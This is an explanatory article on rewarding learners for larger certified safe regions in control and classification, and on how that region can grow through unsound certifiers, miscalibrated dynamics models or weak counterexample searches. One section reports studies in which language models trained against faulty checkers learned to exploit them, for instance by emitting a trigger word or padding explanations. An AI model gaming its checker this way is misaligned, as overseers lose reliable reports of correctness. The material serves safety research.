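# Rewarding a learner for a larger certified safe region: how the certificate can grow without safety

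## What a certified safe region is and where errors enter

A safety certificate is a mathematical object, such as a function or a proof, meant to show that a system stays safe when it starts from any state in some set. The certifier is the procedure that accepts or rejects the certificate, and the certified region is the set of states that the certifier labels as safe. Engineers build certificates for learned systems whose behaviour nobody can work out from their parameters, such as neural networks that balance a pendulum or keep a car on its path, and image classifiers that should give the same answer when someone alters a few pixels. For language models trained against automatic checkers of answers, programs and proofs, the set of responses that the checker accepts plays the same role as the certified region.

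A larger certified region is usually better because the guarantee covers more starting states. Some training methods therefore reward the system in training (the learner) for the size of its certified region, and researchers rank finished systems by the same number. But that number measures only the region the certifier declares safe. The true safe region is the set of states from which the learner stays safe in the real environment, and the certified region can grow to include states outside it.

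### From tested points to a whole region

Engineers usually check a controller by simulating it from, say, a thousand starting states and counting the failures. This doesn't test the states in between or what happens after each simulation ends. Certification covers both by looking for a condition on a single step of the system. If the condition holds at every state in the region, it holds again after the step, and so after every later step.

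Programs routinely prove that an inequality holds at infinitely many states. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe how one of them works in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The program takes a box of states and computes a linear function that lies below the quantity of interest everywhere in the box. If the lowest value of that function is above zero, the quantity is positive throughout the box. Otherwise, the program cuts the box in two and tries again on each half, where the linear function fits more tightly. It also searches for counterexamples as it goes, since a single one disproves the inequality. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

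Training alone does not meet this standard. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which a neural controller learns from penalties at sampled states and the proof over a continuous region comes afterwards.

### The main kinds of certificate

Write x for the state of the system and f(x) for the state one step later, with the learner's controller in charge. A barrier certificate is a function h with this property:

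h(x) < 0 at every unsafe x, and h(x) ≥ 0 implies h(f(x)) ≥ 0.

The set where h is not negative contains no unsafe state and is forward invariant, meaning that a system inside the set never leaves it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo gave conditions for invariance that need to be checked only at the edge of the set. Barrier certificates date from the 2000s.

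The condition depends on f, which is often unknown. A dynamics model, a learned or assumed description of how the environment responds to actions, then has to replace it. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) uses a dynamics model that predicts a range of next states, and requires h to be non-negative across the whole range. The protection holds if the model is calibrated, meaning that its range always contains the actual next state.

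A Lyapunov function V proves something stronger, that the system settles at a target state x*:

V(x*) = 0, and at every other x, V(x) > 0 and V(f(x)) < V(x).

V behaves like the height of a marble in a bowl: it falls at every step until the system comes to rest at the bottom. The set of starting states from which the system returns to its target is the region of attraction:

x(0) belongs to the region of attraction if x(t) → x* as t → ∞.

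Computing this region exactly is rarely possible, but a Lyapunov function V can certify part of it. A level set (all x with V(x) ≤ c) is certified if V provably decreases along trajectories everywhere in it. Showing that V decreases throughout a box is not enough on its own, because a trajectory can leave through a corner while V is still decreasing.

For classifiers the corresponding guarantee is the certified radius r around an input x. With F(x) for the classifier's answer, it satisfies:

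F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < r.

Within a certified radius r of an input x, the classifier's answer is guaranteed to stay the same. The true distance to the nearest change of answer is hard to compute, so methods compute a lower bound on it instead, as *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* (2021) explains. One common method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to the input and returns the answer that the classifier gives most often. *MACER* (2020) trains classifiers to make the certified radius as large as possible.

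### A system small enough to solve by hand

Take a system with a single number as its state:

x(t+1) = 1.5·x(t) + u, with |u| ≤ 1.

The controller chooses u and must keep |x| from exceeding 5. Without control, x grows by half at every step, and u can offset that growth by at most 1 per step.

Suppose x is positive and the controller pushes as hard as it can, so that the next state is 1.5x − 1. Subtracting 2 from both sides gives

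x(t+1) − 2 = 1.5·(x(t) − 2).

Any excess over 2 therefore grows by half at every step, even under the best possible control. From x = 3, the state moves to 3.5, then 4.25, then 5.375, and violates the requirement at the third step. From x = 2.1, the violation takes nine steps. At 2 or below, the push is strong enough to hold the state where it is or bring it down. The same holds for negative states by symmetry, so a controller can keep this system safe exactly when |x| ≤ 2. For a general growth factor a above 1, the same algebra gives |x| ≤ 1/(a − 1), as long as the requirement is no tighter than that.

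Control theorists call this the maximum controlled invariant set. *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems* (2013) defines it as all the initial states that some permitted sequence of controls can keep within the constraints forever. Raising the limit from 5 to 50 would not enlarge the set in this example. States between 2 and 5 satisfy the constraint now but will eventually violate it under any permitted controls. Luo and Ma call such states irrecoverable. A certificate therefore has to do more than check that the current state is allowed.

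Now suppose the learner starts with a policy that uses only half the available control, |u| ≤ 0.5. The threshold drops to 0.5/0.5 = 1, so this policy is safe only for |x| ≤ 1. If the policy uses the full range after training, its true safe region doubles from an interval of length 2 to one of length 4. If the certified region doubles too, its growth reflects a real gain in safety.

### Soundness and completeness

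A certifier is sound if every claim it accepts is true, and complete if it accepts every true claim. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that a sound certifier never misses a violation and a complete one never raises a false alarm. Some authors use "false positive" for a false alarm and others use it for a wrongly accepted case, so "false acceptance" is a clearer term for the second.

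The small system gives an example of a crude certifier that is sound but incomplete. In this example, the policy cancels 1.5x as far as its limits allow, and the claim to check is that every state from 0 to 2 leads to a next state between −2 and 2. The certifier bounds the two terms separately. Since 1.5x lies between 0 and 3 and u lies between −1 and 0, its bounds on the next state are −1 and 3. The upper bound exceeds 2, so the certifier cannot accept the claim, although the claim is true.

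Splitting the interval at 2/3 fixes this. Above 2/3, u is exactly −1, so the next state lies between 0 and 2. Below 2/3, the next state lies between −1 and 1. Both ranges are within |x| ≤ 2, so both pieces pass the check. By symmetry, the same holds for negative x, which proves safety at every state with |x| ≤ 2.

An unsound certifier might instead test random states. Suppose it tests the false claim that the region |x| ≤ 2.2 is safe. Only the states with |x| > 2.13 or so, 3% of the region, leave it in one step. Twenty random samples will miss all of these states slightly more than half the time. When they do, the certifier accepts a region in which 9% of the states, those with |x| > 2, end in failure.

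Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, point out that complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, which in practice keeps it from scaling to networks of common size. Most certifiers for large networks are therefore sound, sometimes only with a stated high probability, but incomplete. When such a certifier returns "not verified", the network may be unsafe, or the bounds may be too loose. Attacks, which search for failures, can overestimate robustness when they find none, whereas a sound certifier can only underestimate it.

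### What a reward for size pays for

Call the certified region C and the true safe region S. Whatever the measure of volume, the size of C splits into two parts:

size(C) = size(C inside S) + size(C outside S).

A reward for size counts the parts of the certified region inside and outside S equally. Suppose two learners start from the timid policy in the example. One learns to use the full control, and a sound certifier accepts |x| ≤ 2. The other keeps using half the control, but a faulty certifier also accepts |x| ≤ 2. Both receive the reward for a region of length 4, although the second learner's region has only length 2 inside S, while the first's lies entirely inside. If the second learner starts from x = 1.5, well inside its certified region, it breaks the requirement after six steps. Growth of the part outside S is false growth.

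In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) state the objective one would want, which is to maximize the volume of the overlap between the certified set and the true region of attraction, S, subject to the Lyapunov condition. They insist that the certified set never overestimate S. But S is unknown, so a training process can normally measure only the total volume of the certified set, not how much of it lies inside S.

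Once the specification (the formal statement of what counts as safe) is settled, keeping unsafe states out of the certified region requires both a sound certifier and a correct dynamics model, which are hard to achieve together. Luo and Ma's algorithm, which includes a term that encourages larger certified regions, recorded no safety violations in simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks with two to four state dimensions. But they say it has no end-to-end formal guarantee, because it relies on non-convex optimization and on neural networks' estimates of their own uncertainty, and worst-case guarantees are hard to get for either.

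A certified region can also grow validly without the learner becoming any safer. Ledesma Martin and Pauli certified a region of attraction for a simulated pendulum, then extended the proof outwards ring by ring without retraining anything. For their best design, the average certified area rose from about 132 to about 821. The controller had not changed, so S had not changed either, and the proof now covered more of it. Comparing certified areas across systems can therefore reward a convenient certificate as much as a safe controller.

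### Where errors enter, and when a learner exploits them

Errors can enter in four places. The dynamics model can be wrong, in which case the certifier's proof describes a system that differs from the real one. The certifier can be unsound, as Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed for earlier implementations of robustness certifiers in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. The measure of size can favor something other than greater safety, as *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues about a popular score for classifiers. The specification can fail to capture what people meant. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, note that the core of the proof checker Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so it accepts proofs of badly written statements too.

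An error of this sort does not have to do any harm. For a learner to game its reward, three conditions have to hold together:

1. A false acceptance exists: something counts as safe or correct and is not.
2. The learner's updates can reach it from where the learner now stands.
3. Reaching it raises the reward.

None of this requires intent. Ordinary training updates move towards whatever pays.

The best evidence for the three conditions comes from language models, where experimenters can plant errors and watch what happens. Its application to certified regions is an analogy, though the arithmetic is nearly identical. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training in which a checker's verdict is the reward. They divide the accepted responses into correct ones and accepted errors, and observe that the expected reward depends only on the sum, just as a reward for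 size depends only on the total size of C. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts a response and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. In an idealized version of training with a fixed checker that accepts every correct response, they prove that reward rises while correctness falls at some stage exactly when, at some moment,

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

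The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained because the checker accepts more responses overall.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) quantified the second and third conditions by planting faults in the checker for simple arithmetic-style tasks. In Gupta and Joshi's account of the results, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" left the language model solving 0.6% of tasks, against 85.6% with a clean checker. The model did not exploit a fault that fired only half the time, because the extra reward was too small. The damage tracked the product of reach (how often the model already produced the trigger at the start) and reward (how much extra reward the trigger brought). The checker's overall error rate, which people usually quote, predicted the damage poorly.

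In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a checker that nobody had deliberately sabotaged to favour a magic word. They trained a language model to explain the decisions of access-control rules, where a program can compute exactly which reasons matter. One flawed checker rewarded citing enough reasons and did not penalise irrelevant ones. The language model learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features in one case where only three determined the decision. The checker's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Other flawed checkers did no harm because their errors left the ranking of good and bad explanations intact. The size of the damage varied considerably across ten replication runs, but its direction was the same in all of them.

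One cannot tell from the reward whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete training record, including every response, verdict and gradient, has the same statistical distribution in both cases. The record depends only on what the checker accepted, so more logging of the same kind cannot help. In their analysis, training could reliably reduce the accepted errors without sacrificing correct responses only if it had some information about correctness from outside the checker.

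## How training rewards a larger certified region

An empty region meets every condition on a certificate because it contains no unsafe state and no trajectory can leave it. A training process that only penalizes violations of the conditions can reach a perfect score with an empty region, so designers add a reward for size. Size also matters for some learners that explore only inside the certified region, because the region must grow before they can improve.

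### Shrinkage without a size reward

Many methods for learning certificates use counterexample-guided training. They search for states where the candidate certificate breaks its conditions, train the certificate to correct it at those states, and repeat until the search finds no violations. Some searches use little compute by following gradients towards likely violations, as attacks on image classifiers do, but they can miss some. Exact searches need much more compute, and either return a violation or prove that none exists.

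*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combined both kinds of search on nine simulated control tasks. Its certificate is a value function V, which estimates how close a trajectory will come to breaking the constraints, or how badly it will break them. The certified region is the set of states x where V(x) ≤ 0. When a state x inside the region leads to a next state f(x) outside it, training lowers the difference V(f(x)) − V(x). It can do this by raising V(x), which removes x from the region once V(x) exceeds zero.

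They report "severe shrinkage" as a result. For five of the tasks, the table gives the share of truly safe states that were certified, with and without two kinds of size term.

| Task (state dimensions) | No size term | Size term on random states | Size term on entering states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Integrator (2) | 0.897 | 0.960 | 0.940 |
| Unicycle (3) | 0.671 | 0.907 | 0.911 |
| Point Mass (4) | 0.180 | 0.549 | 0.594 |
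| Cart Pole (4) | 0.014 | 0.207 | 0.404 |
| Robot Arm (6) | 0.000 | 0.405 | 0.403 |

Without a size term, the robot arm's region vanished altogether.

Both size terms lower V at chosen states to bring them into the region. The simpler one uses random states, so it lowers V as strongly at unsafe states as at safe ones. Yang and colleagues prefer "entering states", which satisfy the constraints now and move into the region in one step. Adding such a state to a valid region keeps it valid, because all the states that follow are already in the region. During training the region is not yet valid, so even this term can add unsafe states. Yang and colleagues expect any size term to do so to some extent, and removing those states takes extra work. Training on the robot arm took 25,200 iterations with the entering-state term and 79,300 with the random one, compared with 3,500 with neither.

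The shares in the table measure how much of the true safe region the certificate covers. They do not count certified states outside it, which the exact search at the end has to rule out. Such states did occur earlier in training on the Double Integrator, where the region was larger than the true one before the counterexample stage began. One cause is that the training equation discounts future violations, which is known to make the region too large.

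### How CRABS works

CRABS, the algorithm of Luo and Ma, needs a growing region more directly, because it collects data only inside the certified region. If the region stayed small, the learner would be confined to what it already knew. Many safe reinforcement learning methods learn what is unsafe by comparing safe and unsafe trajectories, so they have to fail many times first. CRABS instead starts with a policy that is safe but earns little reward, and uses a dynamics model to predict failures. At each step it samples 100 actions from a noisy version of the policy and looks for one whose predicted next states all stay in the region. If there is none, it uses the policy's own action, which the certificate covers.

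CRABS uses a barrier certificate h with one added requirement: h must not be negative at the starting state s₀. Luo and Ma choose a form for h that meets this requirement and also keeps h negative at unsafe states:

h(s) = 1 − Softplus(f(s) − f(s₀)) − B(s).

f is a neural network, and Softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is always positive. B is a hand-written function that is close to 0 at safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. Whatever f computes, the Softplus term is log 2, or about 0.69, at the starting state, which leaves h at about 0.31, and B alone makes h negative at any unsafe state.

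The condition on unsafe states has a small gap. Luo and Ma describe B as equal to 1 when an angle or position is at its limit, but the formula they print reaches 1 only when the angle or position exceeds its limit by 1%. Between those two points, h could be positive at states that are unsafe under the specification.

That leaves training with only the third requirement, that the system never leaves the region. For this, Luo and Ma define a worst-case loss:

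C* = the maximum of −h(s′) over all s in the certified region and all predicted next states s′.

If C* is zero or less, no predicted step leaves the region. Finding the maximum is a hard search problem. CRABS keeps 10,000 candidate states, moves them towards the worst violations with a randomized gradient method, and carries them over from one update to the next. This method does not guarantee that the worst state is among them.

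The size term is the average of relu(h_old − h_new), where h_old is the certificate from the previous round and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. CRABS adds this term to C* with a weight of 0.001. If it is zero everywhere, the new region contains the old one. The term penalizes losing parts of the previous region but doesn't directly reward adding new ones. According to Luo and Ma, the region can also grow as the dynamics model improves, because the model then predicts fewer possible next states, which makes the third requirement easier to meet.

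Each round of training has four steps:

1. Collect data inside the region, usually one episode.
2. Refit the dynamics model. It consists of five networks trained on the same data from different random starts, and its range of possible next states is simply the set of their five mean predictions.
3. Retrain h to lower C* plus the size term.
4. Retrain the policy to earn more reward, and also to lower C*, so that the certificate still covers it.

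### Zero violations, counted along the learner's path

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on two pendulum tasks and two tasks with a pole on a moving cart. In three of the four, the best policy must operate close to the safety limit. Tilt rewards the pendulum for leaning at about 0.41 radians, the largest angle at which it can still balance. Move rewards driving the cart far from the center while the pole stays within 0.2 radians of vertical, and Swing rewards wide swings that must not exceed 1.5 radians. In the fourth task, Upright, the pendulum only has to be vertical.

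CRABS ran four times on each task and had no violations in any of the 16 runs. The four comparison algorithms all had many. Luo and Ma report 80 or more unsafe trajectories for the simple pendulum and several hundred for tasks near the safety limit. Safety lowered the reward CRABS earned on Move and Swing, where Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm with no certificate, earned the most.

The violation totals exclude any violations during the run that produced the safe starting policy. In that run, Luo and Ma trained with ordinary Soft Actor-Critic for 100,000 steps and kept the first saved policy that was safe.

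Luo and Ma also tried a variant with a fixed, handcrafted certificate instead of the learned one. It earned little reward and had many violations. Restricting a learner to a region protects it only if the policy can stay there, and they suspect that the safeguard sometimes had no action that would keep the system in the region.

The zero violation counts also don't cover certified states that the learner never visited. The paper reports no test that starts the policy from such states, and the certificate could be wrong there without adding a violation to the count. This matters little for CRABS, which aims to certify states near the trajectories of its current and past policies, but it would be a serious problem for someone who used the region to choose safe starting points, or its size as a score. Luo and Ma claim no end-to-end formal guarantee that would cover the unvisited states.

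### Four ways to lower the same loss

The following analysis of the loss does not come from the paper. C* depends on the policy, the dynamics model and the search for violations, as well as on h. A change in any of them can lower C* and allow a larger region.

The small system from the previous section, x(t+1) = 1.5·x(t) + u with limits of 1 on |u| and 5 on |x|, is a numerical example of this. Let h(x) = c − |x|, so that the certified region is |x| ≤ c, and suppose the dynamics model predicts the next state to within 0.1. The worst predicted next state from the edge of the region is 1.5c − 1 + 0.1, which is at most c when c ≤ 1.8, so the largest region that passes is |x| ≤ 1.8.

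| Change | Certified up to | Truly safe up to |
|---|---|---|
| The policy uses its full control instead of half | 0.8 → 1.8 | 1 → 2 |
| The dynamics model becomes exact, and its stated range shrinks to zero | 1.8 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| The stated range shrinks to zero around a wrong growth factor of 1.4 | 1.8 → 2.5 | 2 → 2 |
| The search for violations never looks beyond 2 | 1.8 → 5 | 2 → 2 |

Only the better policy makes the system safer. The exact dynamics model lets the certificate cover more of the states that were already safe, while overconfidence and a poor search both produce false growth. When the search misses the region's edge, a larger region passes more easily than a smaller one. For example, from x = 2 the worst predicted next state is 2.1, which lies outside a region of size 2.05 but inside one of size 5.

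CRABS puts more pressure on some of the four than on others. It fits the dynamics model to data alone, so the five networks may make the same errors by accident, but C* does not train them to. CRABS does train the policy and the certificate against C*, so the policy can drift towards actions whose results the dynamics model predicts too favourably, and the certificate can drift towards shapes whose violations the 10,000 candidates miss. Nobody has measured how often either happens in CRABS.

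### Size terms in Lyapunov training

Certificates of stability developed similarly. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) trained a controller and a Lyapunov function V together. It added a size term to the loss, the average of ‖x‖ − α·V(x) over sampled states, to regulate how quickly V rises with distance from the target. The designer tunes α. After each round of training, an exact solver called dReal searched the whole domain for violations, and the process stopped when it found none.

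The resulting regions of attraction were 300% to 600% larger than those of a standard linear controller. For two of the four systems, Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in the solver. They also had to choose the domain in advance, which limited how large the region could become.

Recent methods let the domain grow during training. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) state their objective as maximizing the certified volume, subject to the Lyapunov conditions. The first stage uses Zubov's theorem, which describes a function that stays below 1 throughout the region of attraction and approaches 1 at its edge. Training pushes V towards such a function, using samples from inside and outside the current estimate of the region. The algorithm periodically simulates trajectories that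 start inside the estimate and expands the domain to include the farthest states reached by those that converge. The second stage uses a gradient attack to find counterexamples and trains on them. A separate program, alpha-beta-CROWN, then tries to prove that the Lyapunov conditions hold.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, add an explicit "growth incentive". They place 1,024 anchor states in a band around the edge of the initial region and penalize the certificate for each one that lies outside the current region. The domain expands whenever a gradient attack has found no violations for a set number of rounds, so a weak attack would speed up the expansion. But the final certified region is determined after training, when alpha-beta-CROWN searches for the largest level set it can verify with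 the learned parameters held fixed.

Their main experiment uses a pendulum under disturbance. The certificate has to show that the state stays in the region and that the disturbance has only a limited effect. The certified area grew in three steps:

| Controller | Certificate function | Certifier | Certified area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | Matrix inequalities | 0.16 |
| Initial | Initial | alpha-beta-CROWN | 8.2 |
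| Initial | Trained | alpha-beta-CROWN | 10.8 |
| Trained | Trained | alpha-beta-CROWN | 12.5 |

Junnarkar and colleagues report a 78-fold increase over the older method. Replacing the certifier, with the controller and the certificate function unchanged, accounts for a factor of 51. The first three rows use the same controller, so the true safe region is the same in all three. Only the last step, from 10.8 to 12.5, could reflect a safer controller, but the certificate also changed in that step.

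### Training against a bound

Counterexample-guided training corrects a certificate at individual states, whereas certified training computes a bound on the worst violation anywhere in a box of states and adjusts the networks to improve that bound. This is possible because the bound calculation is differentiable, so gradients can pass through it to the controller, as Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial on alpha-beta-CROWN.

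A learner can improve the bound by making the system safer or just by making it easier to analyze. For example, the crude certifier in the previous section rejected a safe policy because it bounded 1.5x and u separately. Training against its bound would favour a policy with u = −1 for every x between 0 and 2. The bounds on the next state would then be −1 and 2, and the certifier would accept the policy. But the rejected policy and this one are both safe for exactly |x| ≤ 2, so the certified region would grow without any change in safety.

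Easier analysis still has practical value. Yang and colleagues trained their networks to have fewer linear pieces because an exact search would otherwise have to examine a huge number of them. On their quadrotor task, a run without this measure exceeded its two-hour limit, while the final proof with it took 2.9 seconds.

Certified training does not guarantee a large region. In the 2025 comparison by Li and colleagues, a certified-training method by Shi, Hsieh and Zhang succeeded in one of five runs on a cart-pole and certified a volume of 0.93. The two-stage method succeeded in all five runs, with an average volume of 306. The comparison is not exact because the older method treats the system in discrete time steps and the newer one treats it in continuous time.

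### What the final verification adds

Li and colleagues' two-stage experiments show how much the choice of check matters. When they ran only the first stage of training on the cart-pole, every run passed the test with simulated trajectories, but none passed formal verification. When they added the counterexample stage, every run passed both.

Their largest regions, however, have the weakest support. Formal verification became too hard as the number of dimensions rose, so they instead used gradient attacks for six-dimensional systems and simulated trajectories for a twelve-dimensional quadrotor. The paper's headline figure, a region 150,000 times larger than before, comes from a six-dimensional quadrotor. Attacks found no violations in that region, but formal verification proved only that trajectories never leave a smaller set inside it, and that proof took 58 hours.

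In the twelve-dimensional system, more than a million simulated trajectories all converged to the target, yet longer attacks kept finding states that violated the Lyapunov condition. These results are compatible because V can rise briefly along a trajectory that still converges. The region may well be safe even though this V does not prove it.

Junnarkar and colleagues compared the area where their attack found no violations with the area that alpha-beta-CROWN could certify. Before training, both areas were 8.2. After training, the attack found no violations in an area of 13.1, of which alpha-beta-CROWN could certify 12.5. The researchers attribute the gap to loose bounds on the more complex trained certificate.

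In other cases, the region without a proof did contain unsafe states. Yang and colleagues examined a value function that other researchers had trained for a robot dog but not verified. They found a starting state inside its supposedly safe region from which the robot violated its distance limit around an obstacle. Their own verified function excluded that state from its safe region.

A proof covers only the statement given to the certifier. Li and colleagues found a mistake in the released code for one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a vehicle following a path. The code forced the steering input to zero at the target, but staying on the path there requires a nonzero input. The target was therefore not a resting point, and the guarantee that the vehicle would settle there was invalid. Checking the inequalities on V did not reveal the mistake.

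The same limit applies to the dynamics. For their nonlinear systems, Yang and colleagues fitted neural networks to the equations of motion and verified the certificates against those networks. They leave the difference between the networks and the real systems to future work. An exact search would give CRABS a proof in place of its 10,000 candidates, but the proof would still be about the predictions of five learned networks.

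## False growth from errors in the dynamics model

A proof based on an incorrect dynamics model can certify states from which the real system fails, and checking the proof more carefully won't reveal the mistake.

The one-dimensional system from the earlier sections is x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u, with |u| ≤ 1 and |x| ≤ 5. Its true growth factor a is 1.5, and it is safe for |x| ≤ 2. Suppose the engineers don't know a and estimate a range for it. The certifier has to allow for the highest value in the range, so it accepts |x| ≤ 1/(highest a − 1).

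| Estimated range of a | Certified up to | Truly safe up to | Share of the certified region that is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 to 1.6 | 1.67 | 2 | 0% |
| 1.2 to 1.3 | 3.33 | 2 | 40% |

The wide range is calibrated because it contains the real value. Its region is correct, though slightly small. The narrow range looks more precise but misses the real value. If a were 1.3, a system starting at x = 3 would move to 2.9, 2.77 and 2.60 under full control. The real system, starting from the same state, exceeds the limit at the third step.

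A small sensor fault can cause this. If the engineers release the system at x = 0.1 without control, the next state is 0.15. If the sensor reads 0.125, they estimate a = 1.25 instead of 1.5. Underestimating a also moves the edge of the certified region more than overestimating it by the same amount. An estimate 0.2 too low moves the edge out by 1.33, while one 0.2 too high moves it in by only 0.57.

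### Innocent errors and selected errors

The sensor fault would occur whether or not anyone rewarded a large region, but a reward for size can also select for errors that enlarge the region.

The certified region can grow without any gain in safety through the choice of dynamics model. Suppose five teams estimate a as 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7, and the true value is their average, 1.5. Their certified regions reach 3.33, 2.5, 2, 1.67 and 1.43, respectively. Choosing the largest region therefore selects the estimate of 1.3, which is too low. The same happens when one team tries several settings for its dynamics model and keeps the one that gives the largest certified region.

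It can also do so through the policy, even when the dynamics model is fixed. Two policies illustrate this under the overconfident range of 1.2 to 1.3. The steady policy uses a control of up to 0.9 everywhere. The late policy uses at most 0.5 until |x| reaches 2.5, and then the full 1.

| Policy | Certified up to | Truly safe up to |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3.00 | 1.8 |
| Late | 3.33 | 1 |

If a were at most 1.3, the late policy would let the state drift outwards and then bring it back. In reality, full control fails beyond 2, so the late policy cannot bring the state back. From x = 1.5, the late policy breaks the limit at the seventh step, while the steady policy returns the state to zero. A learner that moves from the steady policy to the late one gains a larger certified region but loses almost half its true safe region. Under the correct range of 1.3 to 1.6, the certified regions would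 reach 1.5 for the steady policy and 0.83 for the late one, which ranks the two policies correctly.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of this effect in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, and conclude that accurate prediction alone does not establish safety. A dynamics model can be accurate on average but wrong about the few policies that training finally selects from.

### Why an exploitable pair of policies almost always exists

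Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, turn this kind of reversal into a definition. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect, with each later step counting for less by a factor γ. J depends on the dynamics, so there is one version for the real environment and another for the dynamics model. The dynamics model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

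J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_predicted(π′) > J_predicted(π).

Someone who chooses the policy with the higher predicted reward then gets the worse one. The definition depends only on the order of the policies, so a dynamics model that doubled every reward would be inaccurate but not exploitable.

They prove that a wrong dynamics model is almost always exploitable if the learner has a rich enough set of policies to choose from. A policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state, and J is a ratio of polynomials in those probabilities. At any policy, the real and predicted versions of J therefore each have a direction in which they rise fastest. If those two directions differ at some policy, a small change to that policy can raise the real reward and lower the predicted one. Making that change and making its opposite give two policies, one with the higher real reward and the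 other with the higher predicted reward.

The dynamics model avoids reversing any pair of policies only if the two directions agree at every policy. When ratios of polynomials agree on even a small patch of policies, they agree on all of them, and both versions of J then rank every policy identically. So the dynamics model either ranks all policies correctly or reverses some pair. The result excludes the trivial case in which all policies earn the same, and it requires a policy set that contains at least one policy together with all its close neighbours.

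The result still holds if the learner is restricted to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best achievable reward, or to the set of nearly deterministic policies.

Restricting the learner to a finite shortlist of policies seems a better way to avoid the problem, since a shortlist has no close neighbours, and Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that this works for errors in the reward function. Under mild conditions, any reward function has a substitute that ranks a given shortlist differently without reversing any pair. The proof gradually changes the reward function towards its negative and stops when two policies first tie, which makes the ranking different before any pair is reversed.

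That argument fails for dynamics because the negative of a probability is not a probability. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a small example in which its conclusion is also false. Their task has two states, and each state has one action that earns a reward. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third does so in only one state. The first policy ranks highest, the second lowest and the third in between under any dynamics, so no dynamics model can change their order.

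This example is harmless, since no dynamics model is exploitable on that shortlist. It only refutes the general guarantee that a different but safe substitute exists. They doubt that any simple condition on the task and the shortlist would restore the guarantee, but the question remains open.

### The safe horizon

Tiny reversals may not matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a weaker property. A dynamics model is ε-exploitable if it reverses the order of two policies and the real and predicted gaps between them are both larger than ε. Limiting how far ahead the learner plans can rule this out.

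Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the real and the predicted probability of any event one step ahead. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards count. No reversal larger than ε exists if this horizon is at most

H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

A horizon below √(ε/δ) is a simpler condition that also suffices, but it is strict. With a horizon of 100 steps, the total reward is at most 100. To rule out reversals larger than 1 this way, every predicted probability has to be within about 0.0001 of the real one.

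The formula is almost useless for many controllers. If the dynamics are deterministic and the model predicts even a slightly different next state, δ is 1 and H shrinks to 1 + ε. Dynamics with growth factors of 1.49 and 1.5 would therefore count as maximally different. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, which the systems in the previous section do not have.

### What the theorem leaves open

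The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that a training run will ever compare those two policies or that the difference between them is large. In a three-state example where total reward is at most 10, Bhamidipaty and colleagues computed the largest reversal for two exploitable dynamics models found by random search. The reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the horizon formula could only rule out reversals above 8.79 and 8.52. The theorem also concerns expected reward, which changes smoothly with the policy, whereas the size of a certified region can jump. The steady and late policies show that a reversal in certified size is possible, but nobody has proved a matching theorem.

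Whether training finds such errors is an empirical question. *RENEW* (2026) describes exploitation as the central vulnerability of reinforcement learning with a learned dynamics model. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, reports an unusually well-documented case, though it involves a computer game and no certificate. Kieto trained a policy for a ten-hero battle game entirely inside a learned dynamics model, in imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, and then counted its wins in the real game.

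In two training runs, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games and then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. Nothing that Kieto measured inside the dynamics model tracked the collapse, and the correlation between predicted reward and real wins was only 0.23. In the real games, the policy was learning to stop fighting. The dynamics model gave too much reward for gathering experience safely, and together with a penalty for dying, this made avoiding fights look worthwhile.

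This is a selected error, because the policy moved towards behaviour that the dynamics model overvalued. The penalty for dying, which was part of the reward that Kieto had set, also contributed, and removing it delayed the collapse by about ten updates.

Kieto also tested the original dynamics model on 100 real games played by the final policy. The model had predicted the right number of fallen towers on the games it was trained on, but it predicted 1.79 times the real number on the final policy's games. That figure alone would not prove selection, because any unfamiliar style of play could cause errors, so the collapse is better evidence.

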